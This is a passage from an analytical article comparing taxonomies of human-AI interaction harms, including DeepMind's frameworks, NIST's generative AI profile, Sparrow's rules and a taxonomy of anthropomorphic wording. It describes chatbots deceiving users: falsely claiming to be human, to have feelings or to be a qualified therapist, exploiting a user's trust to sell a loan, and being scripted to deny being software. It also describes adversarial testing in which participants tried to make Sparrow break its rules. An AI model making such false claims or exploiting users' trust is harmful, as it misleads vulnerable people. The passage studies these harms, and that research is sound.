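- Systemic impact evaluation examines effects on society, the economy and the environment, for example whether trust in the news declines.

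Evaluators can apply all three layers to the same risk. To study whether users disclose private information, they could first check how often a chatbot asks for personal details it does not need. They could then randomly assign volunteers to a warm or plain version of the chatbot and compare how much each group reveals. At the third layer, they might study whether the public comes to expect less privacy as such products spread.

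Human-computer interaction was one of six harm areas in 2021, and by 2023 it had become a way of studying all of them. This addresses a problem in the earlier taxonomies, which classified some misplaced trust as misinformation and some as an interaction harm. Under the layered framework, a researcher working on misinformation also has to find out what users believe. The framework was still in use in 2025, when *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, a paper about disagreement among the people who label data for language technology, set out the same three layers.

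Weidinger and colleagues collected every evaluation of social and ethical risk that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023, provided that someone had applied it to a generative AI system. Most examined capabilities, and they described human interaction and systemic evaluations as "rare". They found 83 evaluations of representation harms but especially few in three other harm areas, including human autonomy and integrity, which contains the risks that most need studies of users.

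The survey may slightly overstate the shortage. All 13 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and they acknowledged that their collection might be incomplete. They also excluded studies that nobody had yet applied to generative AI, which would rule out much of the older research on how people respond to voice assistants and scripted chatbots. But that research could not show how people would respond to the systems of 2023, so in practice the gap was real.

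Cost is one reason researchers evaluate human interaction less often than model capabilities. Evaluation at the human interaction layer always needs human participants, and Weidinger and colleagues judged that simulated participants were not yet reliable enough to replace them. Some effects appear only after long use, so researchers have to follow the same people over time. An automated benchmark is cheaper and quicker, and a developer can run it repeatedly while building a model. Announcements of new models mainly reported capability tests, which probably encouraged other researchers to concentrate on them too.

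Weidinger and colleagues thought that the companies building applications were best placed to evaluate effects on users, but the same paper also calls for independent evaluation alongside the developers' own. This seems particularly necessary for user dependence, because a company that earns money from long conversations has little reason to look for signs of it in its own logs.

### Three problems in three schemes

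The table shows where each scheme would put anthropomorphism, exploitation of trust, and misleading self-presentation (giving users a false impression of what a system is). The first two entries in the last row follow the DeepMind paper's wording, and the others are the closest fit.

| Scheme | Anthropomorphism | Exploitation of trust | Misleading self-presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelby and colleagues | Not named; effects under loss of agency or well-being | Loss of agency, or privacy violation | Not named; closest to information harms |
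| Solaiman and colleagues | Effects under trustworthiness and autonomy | Trustworthiness and autonomy | Trustworthiness and autonomy |
| Weidinger and colleagues (2023) | A cause of overtrust | Persuasion and manipulation | Closest to false beliefs, under misinformation |

Misleading self-presentation fits these classifications least well. Shelby and colleagues treat information harms as damage to society's knowledge, which hardly describes one user believing her chatbot is a qualified counsellor. The DeepMind definition fits this case better because it covers any inaccurate information that gives people false beliefs, but its example is a fake video of a nuclear explosion that causes mass panic.

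### What each way of sorting shows and hides

Suppose a man tells a chatbot about his gambling debts because it has become a kind of friend. The company uses this to target him with an expensive loan, which the chatbot warmly recommends, and he signs. DeepMind's earlier taxonomies would put nearly all of this in one area, because the friendly manner, the disclosure and the persuasion all occurred in conversation. The scheme of Shelby and colleagues would classify it as both a privacy violation and a loss of agency. His financial loss would be harder to place, since they define allocative harms by the unequal treatment of marginalised groups.

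Sorting harms by the interest they damage shows why this man's case matters. People outside computing already recognise privacy and autonomy as interests, so a lawyer or regulator can compare his loss with losses that don't involve chatbots. Sorting this way also makes it easier to separate serious cases from trivial ones. The 2021 interaction area included both disappointment with a chatbot and the loss of effective control over a decision, and its name doesn't indicate which is worse.

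Shelby and colleagues made this choice for practical reasons. They thought taxonomies built around one kind of model, among which they listed DeepMind's, were less helpful to people whose products combine several kinds. They also observed that lists of system failures often do little to identify who or what the failures harm. A team working on a social media app can use the same five types of harm for its feed, search box and chatbot.

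This approach hides the common cause. If the privacy team deals with the gambler's disclosure and the marketing team deals with the loan, each may overlook the friendly manner that made both possible. Sorting by situation keeps that cause in view and points to the design of the conversation as the thing to change. This is a considerable advantage for interaction harms, because a single design choice, such as giving a chatbot a caring personality, can affect trust, disclosure and dependence at once.

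None of the schemes follows its principle consistently. The 2023 DeepMind list includes malicious use, which describes someone's intention, next to human autonomy, which is an interest. Within the autonomy area, manipulation is something done to a person and dependence is a condition the person ends up in, so manipulation may lead to dependence. Shelby and colleagues have a subtype for technology-facilitated violence, which is a kind of conduct, and acknowledge that it causes distress and privacy violations, which belong to other subtypes.

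These overlaps make counts of harms unreliable. Shelby and colleagues found multiple types of harm in about 80 per cent of their sources, and they warned against using their taxonomy solely to quantify how much harm a system might do. The same gambler's case could fall under two headings in their scheme but only one in DeepMind's earlier taxonomies.

*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 167 papers on the large general-purpose models that underlie products such as ChatGPT. It used 14 categories of harm and recorded whether each paper raised effects on individuals, society or the natural world. One category, "overdependency in human-computer interaction", names the setting as well as the harm. It appeared in 11 papers (6.6 per cent) as a harm to individuals and in 6 (3.6 per cent) as a harm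 to society, while bias appeared in 71 papers at each level. These counts also need to be read with caution. A paper could count in several categories, so the figures do not add up to the number of papers reviewed. The coding also began with keywords from abstracts, which would miss a paper that discussed dependence only in passing.

Nearly twice as many papers treated dependence as an individual problem as treated it as a social one, a larger imbalance in that direction than in any of the other 13 categories. With 11 papers, this may be chance. It could also mean that researchers picture a lonely user and think less about what happens when a whole profession stops practising a skill.

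Someone recording an incident could avoid much of the confusion by noting the design feature, the user's response and the resulting damage separately. For the gambler, these would be a friendly persona, misplaced trust, and a debt he cannot afford. The user's response is the hardest to record, because the chat log contains what he typed but not why he believed the chatbot was on his side.

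## How does NIST's generative AI profile define human-AI configuration?

The schemes described so far appeared in research papers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency that develops measurements and technical standards, wrote its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) for organisations that build or run AI systems. The document, usually called the generative AI profile after its subtitle, or NIST AI 600-1, lists risks and then gives a much longer list of actions for managing them.

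The profile is a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide from January 2023 that divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A profile applies those functions to one technology or setting. NIST intends both documents for voluntary use.

Human-AI configuration, the seventh of the profile's twelve risks, is the closest to interaction harms. Most of the others concern what a system produces or what a malicious person does with it, such as hacking tools, sexual images of children or instructions for chemical weapons.

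### How NIST made the profile

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed NIST to write a generative AI companion to the framework. NIST consulted an open working group that met online. In April 2024 NIST released a draft under the same title, took comments until 2 June, and published the final version on 26 July.

The working group limited itself to governance, pre-release testing, incident disclosure, and content provenance (tracing where content came from and who has altered it). It did not include how people respond to chatbots. NIST acknowledged that its suggested actions mainly address the group's four subjects, which probably explains much of what is missing from the actions on human-AI configuration.

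### The definition, term by term

NIST defines the risk as "arrangements of or interactions between a human and an AI system" that can lead the person to inappropriately anthropomorphize the system or to experience algorithmic aversion, automation bias, over-reliance or emotional entanglement.

The word "arrangements" makes NIST's category wider than DeepMind's, which covered only conversation. For example, a radiologist might study a scan before or after seeing the software's output. These are different arrangements, though neither involves conversation, and a radiologist who sees the output first may be more inclined to agree with a mistake.

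After the draft, NIST added "inappropriately" to "anthropomorphizing" in its definition. The addition is sensible, since a child who thanks a voice assistant does no harm, but NIST does not say when anthropomorphizing becomes inappropriate. Outside the definition and the suggested actions, it discusses the subject only in a footnote about vocabulary. Some commenters had pointed out that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software. NIST prefers "confabulation", but that word does the same, since psychologists use it for people who produce false memories without meaning to deceive.

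The definition lists automation bias and over-reliance separately, but NIST merges them in section 2.7, its short discussion of the category. NIST says that because generative AI is complex and increasingly reliable, people may over time rely on it too much or wrongly think its content is better than content from other sources, and it calls this an example of automation bias. However, people can think AI content is better without over-relying on it, as when an editor believes that a chatbot writes better than her colleagues but still checks every line.

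This account also covers people like the accountant who stopped checking a tool because of its record, whom DeepMind's interaction area left out.

NIST also observes that automation bias can make other risks worse, including confabulation. If a chatbot summarises a patient's records and leaves out an allergy to penicillin, a doctor who checks the summary against the records loses a few minutes, but one who defers to it may prescribe penicillin. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be, and deference makes it more likely that an error in the output will injure someone.

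Section 2.7 mentions emotional entanglement in one sentence and does not define it. *Emotional Entanglement in Generative AI* (2024), a Stanford Law School note on the draft, uses the term for people's tendency to become emotionally attached to an AI application. Its example is Replika, a chatbot that its developer sells as an "AI Friend". When the developer removed the app's erotic features, some users complained that the company had interfered with their romantic relationship with the chatbot. NIST's final text also cites research on Replika where it mentions emotional entanglement.

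The Stanford note argues that entanglement is harder to foresee in products that nobody designed as companions, and gives OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example. This matters for a voluntary guide because the maker of a companion app knows that its customers may become attached, but the maker of a homework helper may conclude that NIST's sentence applies to someone else. The note's further claim that the risk grows with computing power is weaker, since people confided in ELIZA, which ran on a 1960s computer.

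### Trusting too little

Algorithmic aversion is a reluctance to use an automated system that would help. NIST cites a paper by Dietvorst and colleagues whose title says that people "erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err". A forecaster who sees software miss one storm may go back to her own judgement, even if she misses more storms than the software does.

DeepMind's taxonomies had no category for too little trust. A company worried only about too much trust could keep adding warnings until nobody believed its chatbot. Counting too little trust as a risk means the company also has to ask whether the warnings put people off correct answers.

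Aversion less clearly belongs on a list of harms. Section 2.7 describes the damage as experts depriving themselves or others of the technology's benefits. In the profile's discussion of bias, however, NIST notes that the idea of harm presumes a baseline, and chooses examples in which people end up worse off than if there had been no AI system. By that standard aversion harms nobody, because a patient whose doctor ignores a good diagnostic tool is no worse off than he would have been without it.

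The category can also be misused, because NIST counts aversion only when it is "unnecessary" but doesn't say how to judge that. A hospital that has bought a poor tool could label its nurses' well-founded doubts as algorithmic aversion and send the nurses for training.

### What section 2.7 leaves out

Section 2.7 explains aversion and automation bias and mentions entanglement, but never returns to anthropomorphism, the first problem in the definition and the one that links the others. DeepMind's researchers had traced misplaced trust to human-like language, whereas NIST lists attachment and over-reliance without saying whether the same product feature might cause both. A company that reads section 2.7 learns that users may become attached to its chatbot, but not that the chatbot's name, voice or talk of feelings could contribute.

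The section doesn't discuss what users disclose to chatbots either. NIST links human-AI configuration to six of the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including privacy, but doesn't explain the connection. It reports studies in which users disclosed mental health problems to chatbots and reacted badly to unhelpful replies, but places them under dangerous, violent or hateful content. Its privacy risk category covers training data, leaks and inferences, but not chatbots that encourage users to confide in them. NIST notes that a system may falsely claim to be human under another risk, confabulation.

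### The footnote on misuse

In footnote 5, NIST suggests that organisations could further sort the twelve risks into technical risks, misuse by humans, and risks to society. It puts human-AI configuration under "Misuse by humans (or malicious use)", with information security and abusive imagery.

This is a poor fit, because a widower who becomes attached to a chatbot is using it much as its maker intended. NIST's main text contradicts the footnote by distinguishing between risks that come from abuse and misuse and risks that "result from interactions between a human and an AI system". The footnote also lists data privacy under all three headings, so NIST could have put human-AI configuration under more than one.

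The footnote most likely reflects the April draft, in which the definition of human-AI configuration ended with "abuse, misuse, and unsafe repurposing by humans". NIST had also asked for comments on the same three-way division. The final definition no longer mentions misuse, but the footnote still treats misuse as part of the category.

NIST offers the division only as a possibility, and many readers will skip it. But an organisation that adopts it will look for users who break the rules and respond with stricter terms of use, which would not help the widower. The heading also repeats a problem in DeepMind's first taxonomy, which described interaction harms partly as the user's mistake, and "misuse" is a more serious accusation.

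### From coercion to psychological impacts

NIST's April draft warned of emotional entanglement "such as coercion or manipulation that leads to safety or psychological risks", but the final version in July warned instead that entanglement "could lead to negative psychological impacts".

The later wording describes attachment more accurately. Coercion is an act by one party against another, and attachment is a state a person can reach without any pressure, but the draft made one an example of the other.

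But none of the twelve final definitions mentions a system that manipulates its user, a risk that DeepMind gave its own heading in 2022. One suggested action mentions manipulation, but it concerns people who ask a system to help them manipulate somebody else. The final profile has no obvious category for a chatbot that exploits a lonely man's affection to sell him a subscription, unless the sale also distresses him.

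The reference to safety disappeared too, although a user who gives up medication because a beloved chatbot agreed may come to physical harm.

NIST also cut badly specified goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems from the draft's version of the category. It dropped the draft's warning that when organisations reorganise around generative AI, they may lose track of which content and decisions came from it, and so lose some of their checks on it. NIST should have kept that warning. If a law firm dismisses the junior staff who used to verify citations, even a partner who distrusts the software has nobody to check its work.

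One change broadened the definition instead. The draft attributed over-reliance to "human experts", but the final text attributes it to people in general, including ordinary chatbot users. The final text still describes aversion as a problem among experts.

### What NIST suggests doing

The final profile contains 212 suggested actions, each tagged with the risks it addresses. The Human-AI Configuration tag appears on 58 of them, or 27 per cent: 14 under govern, 10 under map, 23 under measure and 11 under manage. It is the only tag on 17 of the 58.

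The number suggests thorough coverage, but only two of the 58 name a problem from the definition.

| Problem in the definition | Explained in section 2.7? | Tagged action that names it |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate anthropomorphizing | No | Record human-like features of interfaces |
| Algorithmic aversion | Yes | None |
| Automation bias | Yes | None |
| Over-reliance | Yes, as automation bias | None |
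| Emotional entanglement | In one sentence | Consider it when retiring a system |

The action on anthropomorphizing asks organisations to track and document human images, mentions of human feelings, and "cyborg imagery or motifs" in their interfaces. It is concrete, takes little effort, and directs attention to the product's design. But the examples are dated, and fit a website with a cartoon robot better than a chatbot that speaks in a warm voice and remembers what users tell it. NIST also does not say what an organisation should do with the record.

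Under the action on entanglement, organisations should consider users' attachment when they decommission a system. People can grieve when a company withdraws a product, but the Replika users were upset by a change to an app that was still running. The action gives companies no reason to look for attachment while a product is growing.

NIST weakened a third action after the draft. In April it told organisations to disclose their use of generative AI to end users, and listed this among the actions it called the minimum. In the final text it asks them to "consider disclosing" it in relevant contexts, taking account of the purpose, audience, risk and frequency of the disclosure. The softer wording may be justified, because people may stop noticing a notice that appears on every screen. It also makes the action nearly impossible to fail, because a company can follow it by considering disclosure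 and deciding against it.

Some of the other actions would help with the five problems without naming them. One is to involve end users in testing, including in crisis situations, which might reveal how a distressed person reads a chatbot's reply. Another is to avoid judging a system's abilities from anecdotes, which is useful advice for a manager about to rely on one. An appendix gives the example of professional exams designed for humans, which a system may pass without being reliable in the profession.

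For monitoring, the profile proposes that organisations evaluate sentiment analysis, software that estimates from people's words whether they are pleased or annoyed, as a way to gauge how users feel about the system's content. This could mislead organisations into mistaking harm for success, because users who are deeply attached to a chatbot, or who trust it blindly, will often sound delighted.

Many of the remaining actions relate only loosely to the definition. One concerns the wellbeing of workers who see violent material while training a system, and another is for organisations to document the instructions they give to data annotators. Seven of the 58 actions mention provenance, one of the working group's four subjects, compared with the two that name a problem from the definition. In practice, the tag often seems to mean that an action involves people.

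NIST also left the human-AI configuration tag off two actions that needed it. The first is to consider psychological impacts, including anthropomorphization, aversion and entanglement, when setting risk tiers. The second is to record when human operators override a system's decisions, which is the nearest thing in the profile to a test for automation bias. Operators who never override a system that is sometimes wrong are probably deferring too much, while frequent overrides of correct decisions may be a sign of aversion. NIST tagged this action only for information integrity and suggested checking whether the overrides had to do with provenance. NIST planned to put the profile online in a form that lets organisations search for actions by risk, where a search for human-AI configuration would miss both actions without the tag.

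A better test would use outputs whose accuracy the organisation already knows. Staff would review a mixture of right and wrong answers, and the organisation would calculate two rates:

over-reliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown

aversion = right answers rejected ÷ right answers shown

A warning label works if it reduces over-reliance and leaves aversion unchanged. If both change, the label has only made people more suspicious. An appendix to NIST's profile recommends methods that could test this: field tests, including randomised experiments, of how people use AI-generated information and what they do next. However, no tagged action connects those methods to over-reliance or aversion.

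The suggested actions therefore only partly address the defined harms. An organisation could carry out all 58 and still not know whether its users trust the system too much.

### The profile since 2024

The new administration rescinded the executive order that instructed NIST to write the profile on 20 January 2025, according to AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*, a reference page on American AI policy. NIST had already finished the profile and did not withdraw it. The parent framework has a separate basis in a 2020 act of Congress. In June 2026, the overview page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* still offered the profile as a way to identify the risks of generative AI.

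NIST is revising the profile's parent framework, the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), and the framework's web page still described the revision as in progress in August 2026. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The profile had not changed by May 2026, according to AI Era's *NIST AI 600-1*, an independent reference page.

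The definition of human-AI configuration may well survive, because the instruction applies to the framework rather than the profile and human-AI configuration is not one of the three subjects. Its 58 suggested actions are more likely to change if NIST later edits the profile along the same lines. Of these, 25 are also tagged for information integrity or harmful bias, and one recommends risk teams from a wide range of demographic groups.

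NIST has done little visible work on measuring these risks. Its *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from March, lists changing how AI trustworthiness is measured among the agency's aims. Better measures of trustworthiness would help, but they describe the system, not how much its users trust it. The most relevant publication appears to be AI 800-4, a NIST report from the same month on monitoring AI systems after release. AI Era describes it as the first federal report to map the gaps in such monitoring, and says that human factors is the largest of the six categories of gaps.

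## Where do the taxonomies put a system that misrepresents what it is?

None of the main documents has a category for a chatbot that gives people a false impression of what it is, through its design or its statements about itself. Weidinger and colleagues gave an example in 2021 under anthropomorphism, and NIST mentioned another in 2024 under confabulation, its term for false output presented confidently. The two headings suggest different causes, and so different people who should fix the problem.

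Four cases are easy to confuse:

- A human-like design. A company gives its chatbot a first name, a warm voice and a pause before each reply, as if somebody were typing.
- A claim to be human. A customer asks whether she is talking to a real person, and the chatbot answers yes.
- A claim to feelings or experiences. A chatbot recommends a restaurant and adds that it loved the lasagne there.
- A claim to credentials. A chatbot tells a man with a rash that it is a dermatologist.

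A system may invent an identity to serve a goal, but all four cases can occur without such a goal. Each can also occur without the others. For example, a chatbot might tell a user that it is software and later say that it missed her.

The cases also differ in how a tester could check them. A language model's claim to be human or to have eaten lasagne is always false, and an official register will show whether a dermatologist exists. Claims to feelings are harder to check because philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could have any, so a tester who marks "I feel sad" as false has taken a side in that dispute. A typing pause can mislead users, but it can't be false because it asserts nothing.

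### The therapist dialogue

Weidinger and colleagues illustrated most of their risks with short invented exchanges. In their example for anthropomorphism, a user says they feel anxious and sad and think they need therapy, or a friend. The chatbot replies, "Of course, I'm a fully qualified CBT practitioner", and asks when the user feels anxious. CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy, a common treatment for anxiety and depression.

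The discussion below the dialogue does not return to the false qualification. It attributes misplaced trust to what users infer from human-like language, which would make the mistake the user's. But the chatbot in the dialogue states its competence outright, so the user does not need to infer it. Someone who does not tend to see machines as people could still believe the claim, just as they might believe a wrong opening time on a shop's website.

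The example combines three problems. Without the claim to a qualification, the reply would still offer help warmly and begin something like a therapy session, which fits DeepMind's explanation well. If the chatbot had instead written "This system holds a CBT qualification" in a flat, impersonal tone, the explanation would hardly apply, although an anxious person might still follow its advice. The third problem is the question at the end, which invites the user to disclose private information to a therapist who does not exist.

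Misinformation would also have been a reasonable heading. Weidinger and colleagues put bad medical advice there and attributed it partly to the way language models learn, which makes it easier to reproduce associations between words than to represent whether a statement is true. The system's claim to be a therapist could easily arise in the same way, because training data contains many people's descriptions of their own jobs, and a sentence that a therapist might write is a plausible reply to someone asking for therapy.

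If the problem is anthropomorphism, the product's designers should make it seem less like a person and explain its limits to users. If the problem is misinformation, the people who train the model should stop it from making the false claim. The therapist dialogue calls for both, but stopping the claim is more urgent. A notice about the chatbot's limits would contradict its claim to be fully qualified, and the user would have no good way to tell which to believe.

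### False claims to be human as confabulation

NIST treated a language model's claim to be human as false output. In its final profile, it warns that a model "could falsely assert that it is human or has human traits", which might deceive people into believing they are speaking with another person. The warning directly follows a passage on how models sometimes invent reasoning and citations to support wrong answers. The two problems are comparable because both give people a reason to trust the rest of the output.

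NIST's April draft did not include this warning. It also defined confabulation without mentioning its effect on anyone, whereas the July definition adds that false content may mislead or deceive users. In the same revision, NIST dropped deceptive behaviour from human-AI configuration, the category about how people and AI systems interact. The final profile therefore discusses users who mistake a chatbot for a person in the confabulation category instead.

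This placement has one clear advantage over DeepMind's. A false statement is a defect in the product whether or not the user was gullible, so nobody has to show that a customer anthropomorphized the chatbot before asking the company to correct the statement.

The weakness of the confabulation label is the cause it implies. NIST describes confabulation as a natural result of how generative models work, because they produce text that approximates the statistical patterns of their training data. That fits a model that claims to be human by accident, since people wrote most of the text models learn from, and a person who is asked "Are you human?" will usually say yes.

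It fits much less well when a company has planned the claim. Suppose a dating site instructs its chatbot to play Emma, a 29-year-old from Leeds, and never to admit to being software. Emma's statements are false, so they meet NIST's definition, but the model is following its instructions correctly, and a more accurate model might play Emma more consistently. The remedy is to change the instructions, and whoever wrote them is responsible.

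NIST's suggested actions don't fill this gap. Those tagged for confabulation include checking the sources and citations in a system's output and using validated methods to evaluate claims about what a model can do. Neither would prompt a tester to ask the chatbot whether it is human. The two closest actions are recording mentions of human feelings and disclosing the use of AI. NIST tagged these only for human-AI configuration, so a team working through the confabulation actions would miss them.

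The profile also splits the third case awkwardly between two categories. If a chatbot says that it was nervous on its first day at school, the statement is confabulation because it falsely claims a human trait, but an organisation would also record it under human-AI configuration because it mentions human feelings. Two teams could each reasonably assume that the other was dealing with it.

### Sparrow's rules

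Two years before NIST's profile, DeepMind gave testers a way to measure part of the problem. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) described Sparrow, a research chatbot that answered questions and could search the web for evidence. Several members of the team had also worked on the 2021 taxonomy, and the team used it to identify risks, including human-computer interaction harms, that it could write rules for.

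Sparrow's 23 rules included one against pretending to have a human identity and another against claiming "preferences, feelings, opinions, or religious beliefs". *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, a later paper (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), summarises the rules on this subject as four: no body, no relationships, no opinions or emotions, and not human.

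Glaese and colleagues kept each rule short enough for a person to understand without any other context. They then used the rules in a repeated cycle:

1. A participant saw one rule and tried, in conversation, to make the chatbot break it.
2. The same participant recorded whether it had done so.
3. The researchers used these judgements to train a second model, which predicted whether a person would say that a reply broke a given rule.
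4. They trained the chatbot by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for good results. It earned rewards for keeping the rules and for giving replies that people preferred.

The main measure was simple:

violation rate = conversations in which the chatbot broke the targeted rule ÷ all conversations in which a participant tried to make it do so

Sparrow's rate was 8 per cent, much lower than for the untrained versions that Glaese and colleagues used for comparison. This figure is an average over different rules, including rules on threats and stereotypes, so it does not show the share of conversations in which Sparrow claimed to be human. If participants had probed all 23 rules equally often, a chatbot could have averaged 8 per cent by breaking one rule in every attempt and each of the others in just under 4 per cent of attempts.

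The figure also does not describe ordinary use. Participants were trying to cause violations, so people who just wanted an answer would probably have seen fewer. But participants could record only the violations they noticed, and the researchers acknowledged that raters did not always agree. The result is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns one research system from 2022. The method remains more useful because a tester could apply the same rules to any chatbot.

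Glaese and colleagues wrote some of their rules to cover false statements that raters "might not otherwise penalise", such as a chatbot claiming to have a body or to take actions in the real world. If people choosing the reply they like best don't mind such claims, companies that train chatbots only on users' preferences could leave the claims in place, or even encourage them if users find them charming.

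Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind were not entirely sure how to classify these claims either. They listed claims to feelings and opinions under harm but discussed claims to a body under correctness, which is roughly the difference between the 2021 taxonomy and NIST. Earlier researchers had aimed for systems that were helpful, honest and harmless, but Glaese and colleagues replaced "honest" with "correct" because their methods did not address honesty directly. This was a careful choice, because Sparrow's learning to avoid certain sentences is not evidence that it had an accurate picture of itself.

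Sparrow's rule on human identity would probably have prohibited the therapist's reply, since most readers would take a "fully qualified CBT practitioner" to be a person. But a chatbot could get round the rule by claiming to be an AI with a CBT certificate. DeepMind's team also wrote rules on medical, legal and financial advice, but these deal with the advice itself, while a false credential affects how much the user trusts it.

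Human-like design is harder still to test in this way. Glaese and colleagues considered only harms that they could express as rules and reduce through training, and noted that their measures addressed only harms visible in individual outputs. Such a test would not detect a friendly manner that builds a relationship over many conversations.

### Nineteen kinds of human-like wording

DeVrio and colleagues collected chatbot outputs and asked what made them seem human, rather than writing rules and looking for violations. They took 395 cases from 50 sources, including news articles, research papers and social media posts. Each case was one user message and the reply. Someone had already described each system or exchange as human-like or harmful.

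At least two of the five researchers labelled each reply. They worked through the sources ten at a time and stopped when new ones produced no new kinds of expression. By then they had made 3,954 annotations, which they sorted into 19 types. They also proposed five broader "lenses" to help people find more examples: suggestions of inner states, social position, physical existence, autonomy and communication skill.

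The collection contains examples of the second and third cases. Google's LaMDA produced the sentence "I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person". Google's Gemini told a user that it experienced qualia, the felt qualities of experience, when eating pizza. A Meta chatbot mentioned having a nearly new air conditioner that it had never used, which is a claim about living a human life rather than about having a feeling.

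Given these cases, false claims to be human no longer belong in the "anticipated" group, where DeepMind placed anthropomorphism in 2021. The cases do not show how common such claims are, because the researchers looked for striking examples and people are more likely to post a chatbot's declaration of love than a routine answer. About 90 per cent of the sources date from 2022 to 2024, so most of the systems are now old.

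The taxonomy's main contribution is to show how much language falls between an outright false claim and neutral text. A chatbot that writes "I'll try" suggests that it can make an effort and might fail. "Thank you for understanding" implies that it had something in mind for the user to understand. Sparrow's rules would allow both, and most readers would not call either a lie.

Some of this wording is also useful. DeVrio and colleagues point out that phrases such as "I'm not quite sure" may stop people from relying on a wrong answer, but also make the system seem like a good judge of its own limits. A developer who removed every human-like expression would lose that warning. It might be better to express the doubt without using the first person, as in "Sources disagree about this date", though such wording is not always available.

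They also object to drawing a sharp line between human and non-human language, because all language is human in origin and people differ in what strikes them as human-like. A fixed test could also insult some people. A company that treats emotional expression as the mark of a human being implies something unpleasant about people who rarely express emotion. This is a good reason to be cautious about the vaguer types of expression, but the taxonomy does not use it to justify tolerating "I am a person" from a chatbot, and it would be a weak reason for doing so.

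None of the 19 types covers claims to have credentials. The nearest example in the collection comes from Inflection's chatbot Pi, which described itself as a good listener who could help people talk through their issues. Pi offered the kind of help a therapist offers without claiming to be qualified. A check for false qualifications would not flag this, but a lonely user might respond much as they would to a chatbot that claimed to be a therapist.

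The table shows the closest place for each case in the four schemes.

| Case | Weidinger and colleagues (2021) | NIST (final profile) | Glaese and colleagues | DeVrio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like design | Anthropomorphism | Human-AI configuration | No direct rule | Wording only, across many types |
| Claim to be human | Anthropomorphism | Confabulation | Rule on human identity | Self-awareness and identity |
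| Claim to feelings or experiences | Anthropomorphism | Confabulation or human-AI configuration | Rules on feelings and on having a body | Emotions, perspectives or embodiment |
| Claim to credentials | Anthropomorphism, through the therapist dialogue | Confabulation | Rule on human identity, if the claim implies a person | No type of its own |

### Does telling people help?

The obvious answer to all four cases is to tell people they are talking to a machine, and some lawmakers now require it. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243 of 2025, requires a clear notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking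 the chatbot was human. When the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours of continuous use that it is not human.

These duties suit the second case best. A customer who wants to know whether she is talking to a person gets a true answer, and a company that scripts its chatbot to deny being software cannot blame the denial on a model error. A true answer would be worth having even if the notice changed nothing else, because people have an interest in knowing whom they are dealing with.

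The notice does much less to keep users from believing that the system has feelings. Microsoft's Bing Chat once told a user that it had a right to some privacy and autonomy, "even as a chat service powered by AI". Pi described itself as a virtual assistant and a "cyber BFF", or best friend forever. In both examples, which come from the collection by DeVrio and colleagues, the chatbot disclosed that it was a machine while claiming something human. A user could understand from either reply that no person was typing and still believe that the software had interests or affection.

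Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, asserted that the chatbot LaMDA was a person and that people should treat it as one. A notice saying "This is an AI system" would have given him no new information, because he already knew that and believed an AI system could be a person.

Credentials raise a similar problem. Users who read "You are talking to AI" don't learn that the system has no medical licence, and they might reasonably assume that a health company's AI had passed some official examination. A more specific statement, such as "This service is not a therapist and nobody here is monitoring your messages", would correct the mistake that matters. It would help most if it appeared when the user asks for therapy, rather than on a welcome screen long before.

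Disclosure does least to address human-like design, because people respond socially even to systems they know are machines. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, list several features that produce this kind of interaction: a chatbot speaks about its own states, mirrors the user's emotions, remembers earlier conversations and presents its actions as care. They argue that none of these is deceptive by itself, but that together they lead users to interpret the exchange as a human relationship.

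They do not conclude that companies should remove the warmth. They argue that the harm comes from how a relationship develops, so a chatbot that writes "I understand, and I am here" and one that offers a plain list of options could do identical damage if both are available without limit. They add that a colder system can hurt people who are distressed because nobody believes them, and that users who lose a warm chatbot may move to one with fewer safeguards. These arguments are philosophical, not experimental, and "identical" seems too strong, since only the first chatbot says it understands the user. But the argument does count against treating human-like design as a false statement that a company can simply delete.

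Xu and colleagues also criticize rules that apply only to fixed groups, such as minors or older adults, including those that mandate disclosure. Such rules would miss a recently widowed 45-year-old, who may be more likely than a contented 80-year-old to mistake a chatbot's attention for love. Xu and colleagues accept that age still matters for children, whose expectations of relationships may be changing without any sign of it in the conversation. California's reminders for minors fit that exception reasonably well, although elapsed time is a crude guide to when someone needs a reminder.

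An organisation could test which notices work without waiting for better theory. NIST suggests asking users whether a system's instructions are adequate, and the same test could cover disclosure. After a conversation, testers would ask people whether they had been talking to a human, whether the chatbot had feelings, whether it held a professional licence, and whether they planned to act on its advice. A notice that improved only the answers to the first question would satisfy a duty to disclose that the system is AI, but the user in DeepMind's dialogue could still believe she had found a qualified therapist.

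## What does the evidence show about trust, disclosure and dependence?

Later experiments support some of DeepMind's predictions much better than others. Chatbots built on language models can get people to reveal personal information and can change their beliefs, but making a chatbot more human-like does not reliably make people trust it more. Few researchers have measured whether anyone ended up worse off.

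Studies in this field measure different things. Questionnaires record attitudes, such as how much people say they trust a chatbot. Experiments can also record behaviour, such as whether people tell the chatbot their salary. To establish harm, researchers would have to find out what happened afterwards, for instance whether someone used that information to defraud them. Most studies don't follow participants that far, partly because no ethics board would approve an experiment that deliberately exposed them to fraud.

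### The studies behind the original labels

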